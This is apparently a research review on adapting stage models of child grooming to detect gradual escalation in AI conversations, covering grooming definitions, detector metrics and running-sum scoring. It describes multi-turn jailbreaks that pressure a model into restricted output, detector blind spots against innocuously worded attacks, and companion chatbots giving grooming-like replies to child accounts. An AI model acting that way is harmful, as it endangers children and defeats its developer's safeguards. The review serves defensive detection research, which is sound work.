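# Detecting gradual escalation in AI conversations with models of grooming

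## Grooming, gradual escalation and what a detector has to do

Grooming is conduct that prepares a child for sexual abuse and lowers the chance that the child will tell anyone. An adult who grooms a child usually wins their trust, finds ways to be alone with them, asks for secrecy, and gradually introduces sexual talk or contact. Law enforcement agencies first described the pattern in the early 1980s, and research on it grew quickly from the 2000s. Psychologists and criminologists have produced several stage models, which divide grooming into named phases or components, not always in a fixed order.

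Conversations with AI systems can escalate in a similar way. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce something harmful at the end of a long exchange in which no single message looked bad. Either the user or the model can drive the escalation. Because grooming research studies slow, deniable movement towards harm, its models of grooming might help in designing software that detects such movement in AI conversations.

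### What counts as grooming

Grooming has no universally accepted definition. In *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021) reviewed earlier definitions and proposed a new one. They define grooming as a deceptive process that abusers use to make sexual contact with a minor easier while avoiding detection. Before the abuse, the adult may select a victim, gain access to the child and isolate them, build trust with the child and often with the adults around them, and desensitise the child through gradual exposure that makes sexual content or contact seem normal. After the abuse, the adult may work to keep the child silent or to continue the abuse.

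The definition uses the word "may", so none of these components is required. Winters and colleagues also declined to call grooming a fully conscious plan, because they found little evidence that it always is one. Their definition covers grooming in person, and they expect online grooming to differ. They note that the few empirical studies found grooming tactics in only about 30 to 45% of child sexual abusers.

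Online sexual solicitation, meaning an unwanted sexual question, remark or request, is easier to detect than grooming. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* distinguishes solicitation, which needs only one brief contact, from grooming, which develops an intimate relationship with the child over time. A filter that looks for sexual language has a fair chance of catching solicitation, but it may find nothing to flag in grooming for weeks.

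Grooming is hard to spot because most of the behaviour is ordinary. Adults who mean no harm also give children presents and play games with them, and an onlooker can't see the purpose that sets grooming apart. The charity CHILD USA's *Grooming and Prevention* (2026) therefore tells parents and staff to watch for clusters of behaviour, such as secrecy together with favouritism towards one child, and to tighten boundaries without waiting for proof. Hindsight makes grooming seem easier to spot than it is. Winters and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had learned that abuse took place overestimated how well they could have predicted it. Anyone who labels an old chat log after a conviction has the same benefit of hindsight, and so does a classifier trained on those labels.

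### Gradual escalation and the single-message filter

In gradual escalation, a conversation moves towards harm over many turns (single messages by one participant), each of which may look acceptable alone. Message-level detection judges each turn by itself, while conversation-level detection judges the conversation so far.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formally defines the idea for AI conversations as "conversational risk accumulation". The definition has three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a policy; every turn, scored on its own, stays below the filter's risk threshold; and some scoring function that takes the history into account crosses its own threshold. Taken literally, the third condition is very weak, because a function that flags every conversation satisfies it. The difficult part is finding a function that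 flags these conversations but not harmless ones.

Under the second condition, a message-level filter misses gradual escalation by definition. Whether it also misses grooming is an empirical question. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, note that grooming chats often open with an exchange of personal information and the building of trust, and that they are hard to detect in this phase. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, labelled every turn for risk and marked those that only exchange personal information as harmless, because regular conversations contain such turns too. If the opening of a grooming chat reads like two people getting to know each other, a filter with a threshold low enough to flag it will also flag harmless conversations.

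Research on romance-baiting scams, a neighbouring field, demonstrates this fairly directly. In these scams, a swindler builds emotional intimacy with an adult over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had an LLM write 250 dialogues, each covering seven days of the contact and trust-building phases at 30 to 50 turns a day. They ran three commercial content filters over every turn and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any turn in it. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, flagged 2.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues, compared with 97.6% of a set of tax-scam dialogues, which use open threats and urgency. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but when the researchers examined what had triggered the flags, they found that every one was a mistake, including affectionate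 teasing that the filter had classed as harassment.

The OpenAI filter and the third filter, Google's, caught none of the tax scams either, because their makers built them to find abusive language, not fraud. Llama Guard's own results are therefore the informative comparison. On the same kind of synthetic text, it did well when the harm showed in individual messages and failed when it didn't.

### What early detection asks for

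Early detection means raising an alarm while the conversation is still going on and before the harm occurs. A detector has to do this to protect anyone, although one that reads complete logs can still help a prosecutor. In Vogt and colleagues' version of the task, the system examines the whole conversation so far after each new message, then either warns and stops or waits for the next message. It never clears a chat that is still running, because later messages could still warrant a warning. Waiting provides more evidence and makes the eventual decision more accurate, but leaves less time for a warning to prevent harm.

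For AI conversations, *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how early a detector fires by its "detection lead", which is the turn at which the model first gives a harmful answer minus the turn at which the detector fires. A positive lead means the detector fired before the first harmful answer.

Four other quantities describe how often a detector is right, and they can be calculated from counts in *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026). Corll tested a scoring formula on 588 conversations that contained an attack on a chatbot and 10,066 harmless ones. The formula flagged 534 of the conversations with attacks and 121 of the harmless ones.

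Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, here 534 out of 588, or 90.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 121 out of 10,066, or 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 534 out of 655, or 81.5%. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here about 5.5%.

The base rate belongs to the traffic and not to the detector, but precision depends on it heavily. Keep the 10,066 harmless conversations and cut the number of attacks, and the 121 false alarms stay where they are while the correct ones dwindle. In the test set that An, Ryu and colleagues used, 69 grooming chats sit among 11,733 normal ones, a base rate of about 0.6%, and real platforms may well be lower still. (In those 69 chats the "child" was a decoy, an adult posing as a child online.)

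All four numbers also depend on what "harmful" means. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some collections of AI conversations count every malicious attempt as positive, while others count only the attempts that worked. Recall on one kind can't be compared with recall on the other.

### A small example

Suppose a detector gives each turn of a conversation a risk score between 0 and 1, and seven turns score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. A message-level filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them.

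Averaging the scores does not help. The average here is about 0.26, and no weighted average of the turns' scores can exceed the highest one. Corll proves this and points out that a long run of equally suspicious turns therefore gets exactly the same score as one such turn.

Adding works better. Let $x_t$ be the score of turn $t$, start from $S_0 = 0$, and keep a running sum

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.2)$$

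with an alarm as soon as $S_t$ rises above 0.5. The 0.2 is a baseline, roughly what a turn of harmless conversation scores. Only the excess over it counts. The maximum with zero stops a long quiet opening from piling up credit that would cancel out later risk, which matters if the person doing the escalating is patient.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising scores | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
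| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| Same scores reversed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Running sum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The sum crosses the threshold at turn 7, in a conversation where the message filter passed every message. The method is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and dates from 1954. Yan and colleagues apply it to AI conversations, converting the scores to log-odds and setting the baseline to the average over harmless conversations.

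The lower half of the table shows a weakness of the running sum, which measures the amount of risk above the baseline but not whether the risk is rising or falling. When the same seven scores are reversed, so that the conversation starts at its worst and calms down, the alarm goes off at turn 4, three turns earlier than it did for the escalating conversation.

Corll patches this by adding a fixed bonus when the scores of three or more consecutive turns strictly increase. In the example, the rising conversation would earn the bonus at turn 4, after scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the reversed one would never earn it. The bonus detects rising scores but doesn't identify what caused them, since a score of 0.3 might come from a crude joke or from a request for secrecy.

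A sum also cannot detect what the individual scores miss. Corll's formula had a recall of zero on two further collections of attacks, whose wording was deliberately innocuous. Its scores come from matching suspicious phrases, and these attacks contained none, so their scores added up to zero.

Stage models could show both the direction and the kind of change in a conversation, for example that it has moved from friendly interest to questions about parental supervision and then to sexual topics. Even a loose order would be useful. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* describes one well-known sequence and reports that its stages typically, but not always, occur in that order.

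### Who is escalating towards whom

"Escalation in AI conversations" covers several situations in which different people are at risk, and results about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

The stage models describe one person grooming another. An adult writes to a child, a detector examines messages from both, and the harm mostly happens outside the text, in a meeting or in abuse that follows.

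In the next arrangement, a user gradually pressures a model into providing something its developer trained it to refuse. People in the field call this a multi-turn jailbreak. In one pattern from the taxonomy by Mishra and colleagues, the user repeatedly reframes a restricted request and rewards partial compliance, while the model shifts from refusing towards helping. This resembles desensitisation, but the target is software and the harm is whatever it outputs.

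A user can also employ a model against a third person. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations and found that LLMs were already widely used there. They also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 participants chatted with an LLM and a person, believing both were human. When asked to install an app, 46% complied with the LLM's request, compared with 18% for the person's. The sample was small and the app harmless, but the experiment shows why the model's provider would struggle to detect such a scam. The provider's logs contain warm, attentive conversation, and a human accomplice would probably ask for the money somewhere else.

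Finally, a model can escalate towards its own user. This worry centres on companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or role-play. Adult researchers for ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) spent 50 hours talking to bots on Character AI from accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming and sexual exploitation. Some of the behaviour closely matches the stage models, including excessive praise, claims of a special relationship and instructions to hide it from parents. The word "grooming" is an analogy here, since nobody has shown that a chatbot has the purpose that defines the human offence. The group also counted each harmful reply separately, so its total shows how often bots produced such replies but not whether the conversations built up to them.

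More recent cases leave the same gap. Barmann (2026), in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, reports a California lawsuit against Google and the maker of PolyBuzz, a sexual chatbot app. The mother alleges that a YouTube advertisement drew her nine-year-old daughter to the app and that the girl could download and use it without seeing an age-restriction message. If true, this is a failure to keep a child away from sexual content, which can happen without any escalation. To show that a model escalated, one would have to measure drift, a change in the model's behaviour or internal state over a conversation, and then show that the drift was harmful, since much drift is harmless.

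### The argument for borrowing

Researchers have already borrowed a stage model in this way for fraud against adults. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) prompts an LLM to assign each chat message to whichever of seven romance scam stages fits it best. An LLM will label almost any message if told to, so the labels alone are little evidence that the stages fit. The case for applying a grooming model to AI conversations depends on four claims.

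1. Grooming has recognisable components, which recur across cases and which people can identify without knowing how the case ended.
2. These components leave traces in text before the harm occurs.
3. Detectors can read the traces with tolerable error, at the base rates of real traffic and early enough to matter.
4. Conversations with AI systems share the structure, so that what works on grooming chats has some reason to work on them.

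Some of these claims could be true while others are false. A classifier might score well on grooming chats by picking up sexual vocabulary, which would appear to support the third claim but would not support the first. This is a real possibility because, as An, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a review of research on online grooming, social scientists describe a staged process, while computer scientists have often reduced it to a static classification task. The first three claims could also be true of adults who groom children while the fourth is false, or while the fourth is true for companion chatbots but not for jailbreaks. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and the following sections take them in order.

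## The stage models of grooming

The first claim, that grooming has recognisable components, is based on stage models, which list overlapping but not identical components. Four models cover most of the subject. A typology of online grooming from 2003 and a discourse model from 2016 come from chats between offenders and adults posing as children. Luring communication theory, from 2007, and the Sexual Grooming Model, which a panel of experts reviewed in 2020, come from publications about abuse in person. Much of what an offender does in person never becomes a message, so a text classifier cannot detect it.

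### Two sequences

Rachel O'Connell developed the 2003 typology by posing as a child of 8, 10 or 12 in teenage chat rooms and observing how people with a sexual interest in children behaved there (*Paedophile activity on the internet*, 2005). The model draws on about 50 hours of these conversations. The main finding, as the University of Central Lancashire announced it in *Talking the language of on-line abuse* (2003), was that offenders pass through conversational stages, winning a child's trust before the talk becomes increasingly sexual.

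*A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders* (Black, Wollis et al., 2015) lists five stages. In friendship forming, the offender uses small talk to learn the child's age, gender and interests. In relationship forming, the offender also talks about family, school and friends, and makes a show of sympathy. In risk assessment, the offender asks where the child is and when the parents are around, to judge how likely discovery is. In the exclusivity stage, the offender presents the relationship as one of special trust and discourages the child from telling anyone. The sexual stage consists of explicit talk and plans to meet.

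The number and order of these stages are not firmly settled. O'Connell's thesis also mentions a phase of victim selection, while Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam (2016), in *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments*, count a sixth, concluding phase, in which the offender tries to reduce the child's fear and the risk of getting caught. Black and colleagues add that an offender may return to friendship forming many times, and may first bring up sex during risk assessment to see how the child reacts. O'Connell called the findings preliminary. The same person played the child and sorted the results, which is reasonable for exploratory research but provides only weak evidence for a fixed order of stages.

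*Entrapping the Innocent* (Olson, Daggs and colleagues, 2007) developed luring communication theory from existing publications using grounded theory, a method in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. In this theory, an offender first gains access to a child and then starts a "cycle of entrapment". How the offender and the child respond to each other afterwards helps to sustain or disrupt the abuse.

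Deceptive trust is the core of the cycle. Campbell (2009), in *False Faces and Broken Lives*, quotes the theory's description of it as the offender's ability to cultivate relationships with potential victims, and possibly with their families, for sexual ends. The other three parts are grooming, isolation and approach. Olson and colleagues use "grooming" more narrowly than usual, to mean preparing the child to accept sexual contact. It has two forms, desensitisation and reframing (presenting sexual activity as appropriate or good for the child). Isolation can be physical or mental. Approach, the attempt to meet the child for abuse, comes last and requires established trust and fairly advanced isolation.

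### From phases to functions

Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues thought that software builders had borrowed luring theory too casually. Their example is a 2009 detection project by Kontostathis, Edwards and Leatherman, who adapted the theory to chat by treating entering a chat room and exchanging greetings as part of gaining access, and by adding slang, abbreviations and emoticons to one of the stages. Nearly every online conversation has these features, so they can't help a detector distinguish grooming from harmless chat.

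Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues developed their own model using 24 chat logs, about 75,000 words, in which men later convicted of offences wrote to decoys from Perverted-Justice, an American volunteer group. They took a first set of categories from the literature, tried it on eight of the logs, revised it and then coded the whole collection. They analysed only the offenders' messages.

The result still has three phases: access, entrapment and approach. What changes is the inside of the entrapment phase, which contains four processes with no fixed order:

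- deceptive trust development, through personal details, talk about relationships and activities, praise and small talk;
- isolation, physical or mental;
- sexual gratification, which covers desensitisation and reframing;
- compliance testing, in which the offender gauges what the child will go along with.

The processes overlap because one message can serve several purposes, and the researchers allowed several codes for the same stretch of text. A single compliment can build trust, introduce a sexual topic and mark the relationship as special. A classifier that has to pick one stage for each message would lose most of this information.

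Compliance testing was new, and two of its forms could mislead a detector. The offender may appear to leave a decision to the child, or may voice caution that one would expect from the child. Such messages look respectful or even protective when read alone. A filter that treats safety advice as a good sign could lower its risk score while the offender is testing the child's compliance.

Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues preferred the label "sexual gratification" to the older term because, online, the sexual talk already seemed to satisfy some of what the offenders wanted. The anti-grooming law under discussion in Britain in 2003, by contrast, focused on whether a reasonable person would worry about the purpose of a later meeting. If part of the abuse happens in the chat itself, a detector that flags a conversation just before a meeting does so after some of the abuse has already happened.

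The evidence for the model is weaker than its detail suggests. The researchers settled coding disagreements by discussion, as is common in discourse analysis, so there is no figure for how often independent readers would agree. They coded trust-building about 1.7 times as often as sexual content and more than six times as often as isolation. Logs with more trust-building also tended to have more sexual content, isolation and requests to meet, with correlations of roughly 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign that trust matters more than any other process, but they appear to have correlated raw counts, and the counts for every process can rise with the length of the chat.

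### Seventy-seven behaviours and eighteen experts

In *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) instead wanted a list of behaviours that others could observe and measure, in a form simple enough for parents, teachers and police. They considered luring theory too complex for that. They started from a five-stage model that Winters and Jeglic had proposed in 2017.

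To find behaviours for the stages, the researchers searched four databases and the reference lists of the sources they found. They selected 69 of 1,363 sources by title and abstract, and kept 51 after reading the full texts. They excluded work on online grooming. They then listed every distinct behaviour described in the 51 articles and books, which gave them 77 candidates.

They then compiled a list of 99 authors who had published on the subject, found working email addresses for 44 of them, and got completed surveys from 18. All 18 had published empirical research on grooming, and ten also had clinical experience with offenders. Each expert rated every stage and every behaviour from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (very relevant). For each item, the researchers calculated an item-level content validity index:

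$$\text{I-CVI} = \frac{\text{number of experts who rated the item 3 or 4}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

An item needed an index of at least 0.78 to stay. With 18 experts, that means 14 votes, since 14/18 rounds to 0.78. All five stages and 42 of the 77 behaviours passed.

| Stage | Experts who found it relevant | Behaviours kept | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim selection | 16 of 18 | 9 | Traits and circumstances of the child, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or little supervision |
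| Access and isolation | 17 of 18 | 5 | Youth organisations, influence over the family, time alone with the child |
| Trust development | 17 of 18 | 10 | Attention, affection, compliments, gifts, a good reputation |
| Desensitisation | 17 of 18 | 10 | Sexual talk, pornography, gradually increasing touch |
| Maintenance after abuse | 16 of 18 | 8 | Secrecy, rewards, blame, threats of separation |

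The experts also assigned each behaviour to one or more stages. For 39 of the 42 behaviours, most experts agreed with the assignment Winters and colleagues had made beforehand. One behaviour, threatening the child with abandonment or a family break-up, moved from trust development to maintenance. Two others received equal support for access and for trust, and stayed where the researchers had put them.

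### Relevance and prediction

This procedure establishes content validity, meaning that people who know the subject agree that the items belong to it. This is useful because nobody had checked even that for any grooming model before 2020. The procedure doesn't establish predictive validity, which would mean that a person who shows these behaviours is likely to abuse a child. Winters and colleagues state that they had not yet tested the model on cases of abuse.

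A behavior that most groomers show can be weaker evidence of grooming than one that fewer of them show, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one in every 100 adults who spend time with a child is grooming that child, and that 90% of the groomers and 60% of the other adults pay the child compliments. Multiplying the odds of grooming, 1 to 99, by 0.9/0.6 gives a probability of about 1.5%, so a compliment is very weak evidence of grooming. Now suppose that half of the groomers encourage secrets and only 1% of the other adults do. If an adult encourages secrets, the odds of grooming go up by a factor of 50, and the probability rises from 1% to about 34%.

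An expert could fairly call both compliments and encouraging secrets very relevant to grooming, and the panel gave them the same index, 0.89. It unanimously rated giving the child attention and being affectionate as relevant, though good grandparents do both. The index depends only on how the experts connect a behaviour with grooming, not on how common the behaviour is among other people. Winters and colleagues acknowledge this problem and, like CHILD USA, recommend looking for clusters of behaviours.

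More recently, Metcalf, Thompson and colleagues (2026; abstract in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims in Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026) had 99 psychologists and education professionals judge how clearly various behaviours indicate grooming in schools, which is closer to what a detector has to do. The raters found desensitising behaviours the clearer signs and considered all of them red flags or reportable. They said the same of only a little over a quarter of the relationship-building behaviours, and agreed less about which of those were a problem. These judgements are still opinions and were not tested on cases. But if they are right, relationship-building, which Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues found to be the most frequent part of grooming in chat, is also the part that people find hardest to judge.

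The panel is also somewhat circular. The researchers recruited experts who had published on grooming, then showed them behaviours taken from publications on grooming, so some of the 18 may have been endorsing their own ideas. Winters and colleagues raise a similar concern, that experts might approve an item because it is familiar from theory and not because offenders do it. They reply that the panel would then have kept most of the list, but it rejected nearly half. This is decent evidence that the experts were thinking about the items, but it can't show that their choices match what offenders do.

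The 42 behaviours should not be treated as a strict checklist. Seven of them received exactly 14 votes and seven of the rejected ones received 13, so a single changed vote could have moved any of these 14 items on or off the list. A good reputation in the community narrowly made the list and remarks about the child's body or clothes narrowly missed it, although the remarks are surely more useful to software that reads messages.

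### Where the models differ

All four models include trust-building, some kind of isolation, secrecy and the introduction of sex. They differ on what counts as each and where it belongs in the sequence.

| | Online typology (2003) | Luring theory (2007) | Discourse model (2016) | Sexual Grooming Model (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Online chat | In person | Online chat | In person |
| Trust | Friendship and relationship stages | Core of the cycle; may include the family | Five kinds of talk, from praise to small talk | Ten behaviours, including gifts and local reputation |
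| Isolation | No stage of its own; partly in risk assessment and exclusivity | Physical and mental | Physical and mental, both visible in messages | Outings, overnight stays, separation from family and friends |
| Secrecy | Exclusivity stage, before the sexual stage | A means of preventing disclosure | Part of isolation | Maintenance stage, after the abuse |
| Desensitisation | Not named separately; sexual stage | Verbal and physical, alongside reframing | Explicit or implicit sexual language and images | Sexual talk, pornography, touch |
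| Order | Numbered, with returns to earlier stages | Access first, approach last | None within entrapment | Numbered, but not assumed to be fixed |

The disagreement over secrecy could cause serious errors in a detector. Suppose an adult asks a child not to mention their friendship to anyone. An annotator using the 2003 typology would label the message as exclusivity, a stage that comes before the sexual one, and treat it as a warning. The Sexual Grooming Model has its secrecy behaviours in the last stage, so an annotator who took the stage numbers as a timeline would conclude that abuse had already happened. The model doesn't rule out an early request for secrecy, and the error comes from using its stage numbers to measure how far a conversation has progressed.

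Normalising has the same problem. In luring theory, reframing helps prepare the child for sexual contact, while the Sexual Grooming Model lists persuading the child that the behaviour is acceptable among the steps an offender takes after the contact. Both could be true, since an offender may need to persuade the child more than once, but a label that covers only one of these times would miss normalising at the other.

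Only some of what an offender does to isolate a child appears in text. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues count messages in which an offender checks whether an adult is supervising the child, has the child delete records of the chat, or takes the child's side against the parents' rules. The first two are fairly distinctive, but the third is not, because teenagers' friends do it all the time. In the Sexual Grooming Model, isolation mostly consists of arrangements in the physical world, so a chat log would contain at most the planning.

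Desensitisation is the most visible component in text. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues note from luring theory that offenders try to make it look accidental in person, but in the online chats they often used openly sexual language. A word filter would catch less of the implicit form, which relies on metaphor and romance, and of reframing, which may use hardly any sexual words. Five of the ten desensitisation behaviours in the Sexual Grooming Model involve touch or nudity and need not produce any text.

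Trust, by contrast, appears throughout the chat logs, but much of it is ordinary conversation. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues suspected the same of their own "activities" category, which covers hobbies, music and plans, because it tended to rise along with almost every other strategy.

The order of the stages matters because a detector can use it to tell where a conversation is heading. A detector based on the 2003 typology could raise its estimate when risk assessment follows friendship forming, while one based on the discourse model would count how many different processes had appeared, in any order. Winters and colleagues leave open whether the stages follow a fixed order, and give good reasons for caution. A parent who abuses a child already has access and can skip the early stages. An offender who meets resistance during desensitisation may go back to building trust, and may well be doing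 both at once.

### What the chat leaves out

Victim selection mostly happens outside the conversation. The nine items under this heading in the Sexual Grooming Model describe the child and the child's home, and an offender can notice that a child is lonely without sending a message. Online, an offender may choose a target by watching a chat room for teenagers, which leaves no trace in the private messages that follow. A detector that begins with the first message therefore misses this stage.

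Some selection of victims continues during the chat. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues cite research in which online offenders contacted several children at the same time, and suggest that compliance testing helps offenders find the most vulnerable one. However, much of the evidence of this selection is a pattern across conversations, in which one adult account writes to many children and drops those who don't respond. A platform could look for that pattern, but a classifier that receives one chat at a time can't detect it.

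A log of messages to the child also leaves out the offender's dealings with other adults. Offenders who groom in person often win over parents and colleagues as well as the child, and Winters and colleagues describe how some acquire a respected position or take up work that brings them into contact with children. Campbell found the same effort in written accounts from 33 imprisoned men in a treatment programme. One man wrote that he presented himself at work as reliable and valuable so that nobody would suspect him, and another that he acted appalled when somebody confronted him. Such behaviour is part of why the abuse goes undetected.

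People have still applied in-person models to text. For example, Crowell, Segerson and colleagues (2020) applied luring theory to online offenders in *Using Luring Communication Theory to Analyze the Behavior of Online Sexual Offenders*. It is sensible to test how widely a model applies, but anyone who does this has to decide what an absent stage means. Victim selection and access together account for 14 of the 42 behaviours in the Sexual Grooming Model, and hardly any of the 14 would appear in an offender's messages to a child. A classifier that scored chats by how many of the five stages they contained would therefore score real cases of online grooming too low, because it would expect evidence that a chat log could not contain.

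## How well the stages fit real cases

A detector could use two claims from stage models. The first is that offenders go through the stages in roughly a given order, and the second is that the behaviours in those stages are more common in grooming than in ordinary relationships between adults and children. The evidence against a fixed order is fairly strong, at least online. The evidence for the second claim is mixed, because some behaviours distinguish grooming from ordinary contact very well but the most common ones hardly do.

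### Order

In *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka (2012) had a psychologist label 75 Perverted-Justice chats with O'Connell's five stages and a concluding stage, in which the offender arranges to meet the child. Relationship forming took up about 40% of the 47,416 lines, sexual talk about 24% and arrangements to meet 17%. Friendship forming, risk assessment and exclusivity took up less than 8% each.

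The chats that Gupta and colleagues studied changed stage about 27 times on average, while a chat that went through the six stages once would change five times. The average follows from their count of 404 moves out of the concluding stage, which made up a fifth of all moves. Talk of meeting had no typical position in the chats, although they had expected to find it at the end.

One part of the stage order did hold, in that the chats always opened with friendship forming. But the coding scheme partly guarantees this result, because an exchange of pictures or contact details counted as friendship forming if it came early in the chat and as relationship forming if it came later.

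Black and colleagues tested the sequence on 44 transcripts from the same archive. They cut each transcript into five equal parts by word count, one for each of O'Connell's stages, and counted the words they associated with each stage. Friendship and relationship words were spread evenly over all five parts. Risk-assessment words peaked in the first two parts, earlier than the model predicts, and sexual words did not peak in the last part.

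This is a harsh test, because equal parts imply that every stage takes the same number of words. If relationship forming fills 40% of a chat, even an offender who followed the stages in perfect order would fail, because that stage would spread over three of the five parts.

The hand-coding in the same study is more convincing. Black and colleagues recorded where each offender first used each of eight strategies. Of the 29 men who asked about the child's sexual experience, 18 first did so in the first fifth of the transcript. An offender who followed the stages in order, in the proportions Gupta and colleagues found, would not reach the sexual stage until about 60% of the way through.

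These figures don't show that offenders use their strategies mainly at the start of a conversation, though. If a man pays five compliments at random points in a transcript, the chance that at least one falls in the first fifth is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Flattery first appeared in the first fifth for 32 of the 39 men who used it, or 82%, and about eight compliments per man at random points would produce that rate. The results rule out a strict sequence but are compatible with almost no order at all.

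Exclusivity is the stage most likely to have its own place in the sequence. Words from that group were more frequent in the third and fourth parts than in the first, and 11 of the 13 men who declared love or trust did so only after the first fifth. But the timing of these declarations is weak evidence, because a single declaration at a random point would fall after the first fifth 80% of the time.

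### Speed

The men in those two studies were writing to decoys. *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (Powell, Casey and Rouse, 2021) analysed 38 logs of chats between convicted men and real children aged 13 to 15. Two Australian police organisations supplied the logs. The men had found the children through random friend requests, social network posts and group chats. The researchers identified 72 tactics in the men's messages and grouped them into eight "moves", such as defining the relationship or seeking contact.

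Expressing a wish for sexual activity was the most frequent move, at 35% of the total. Managing resistance, which covers apologies, retractions, reassurance and pressure when a child seemed reluctant, came next at 15%. Powell and colleagues mapped 15 randomly chosen chats from beginning to end, found constant switching between moves, and called the progression haphazard. Contact lasted a median of 16 days and a maximum of 174, but sexual requests often came early.

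A cluster analysis, which groups cases by similarity, divided the men into three types. The largest group, 20 of the 38, raised sex early, sometimes at first contact. They averaged about three sessions with the child and had little interest in meeting. Another 13 averaged about seven sessions and tended to move on if the child did not go along. Only five resembled the patient groomer described in the stage models. They averaged about 13 sessions, insisted on secrecy and made elaborate plans to meet.

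The groups are tentative. Powell and colleagues sorted 38 men into groups by 38 tactics, then used the same tactics to show that the groups differed, which was almost certain to happen. But the finding that many of the men moved fast doesn't depend on the groups, because it is visible in the maps of individual chats.

It is harder to say how common fast offenders are in general. In parts of Australia, asking a child for an image can itself be an offence, so police can build a case on a chat that never approaches a meeting. The Perverted-Justice archive instead favours chats that led to plans to meet, because its volunteers agreed to a meeting and then called the police. Each collection probably over-represents one kind of offender. Powell and colleagues also cite *Offense processes of online sexual grooming and abuse of children* (Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech, 2017) for the view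 that online offending may involve no grooming at all.

Long build-ups are unusual even in the decoy chats. Tudini, Ey and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting children online*, took the 100 most recent transcripts they could get from the archive and removed six in which the offender had an overtly sexual screen name or sexual talk began within the first 12 posts. In the other 94, they looked for the post where the conversation turned sexual. The ten chats with the longest build-ups contained 48.2% of all the talk before that point, so their build-ups were on average about eight times as long as those in the remaining 84.

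The turning point was hard to locate. Tudini and colleagues found many questionable posts before any clear transition, and asked a linguist from outside the team to help. Measuring how early a detector fires requires deciding where the sexual part begins, and readers may disagree about that.

News Sniffer's *Online grooming of children often 'alarmingly fast', researchers find* describes work by Lorenzo-Dus and Izura on chat logs in which some offenders needed only 18 minutes to arrange a meeting. According to Lorenzo-Dus, the fastest offenders used small talk and praise to build trust quickly. An offender who moves fast may therefore have shortened the trust-building rather than skipped it.

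### What speed does to a detector built for slow escalation

A filter that checks each message separately can catch an offender who sends sexual messages at first contact as easily as it catches solicitation. A detector of slow escalation helps most in the minority of chats with a long build-up, and adds little in the rest.

A running sum of risk scores would still flag a fast chat, but Corll's bonus for three or more strictly rising scores fits the Australian logs badly, because 56% of the resistance-managing moves came directly after sexual ones. If a man makes a sexual request, apologises when the child hesitates, and tries again, the risk scores would go up, down and up again, and a rule that looks for an unbroken rise could miss the pattern.

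Powell and colleagues suggest scanning instead for explicit sexual content close to words that soothe a distressed or reluctant child. This is sensible and doesn't rely on stages. But it would work only after the first sexual message, so it could limit the abuse but not prevent it from starting.

Fast offenders can also make a detector look better than it is. A filter that reacts only to explicit sexual messages would probably flag most of the 38 Australian chats eventually, and so achieve high recall, even though it can't recognise a slow build-up. Testing for that ability would require reporting a detector's results on the slow chats separately and measuring how many turns before the first sexual message it flagged the chat. In a collection of 94 chats where ten supply nearly half of the build-up, such a test would depend on the behaviour of very few men.

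### Behaviours that ordinary adults share

Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2022), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, compared 411 American adults who had experienced sexual abuse before the age of 18 with 502 who had not, all recruited through an online survey site. The survivors reported which of the 42 behaviours in the Sexual Grooming Model their abuser had used. The researchers randomly assigned the others to think of a male relative, a man outside the family, or a community figure such as a coach or teacher. Each person in this group answered the same 42 items about the man of that kind they had the most contact with as a child.

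The survivors reported an average of 13.7 of the 42 behaviours, and the comparison group 6.8. The overall difference had an effect size of *r* = 0.42, where 0.1 counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. A randomly chosen survivor would have reported more behaviours than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about three times out of four.

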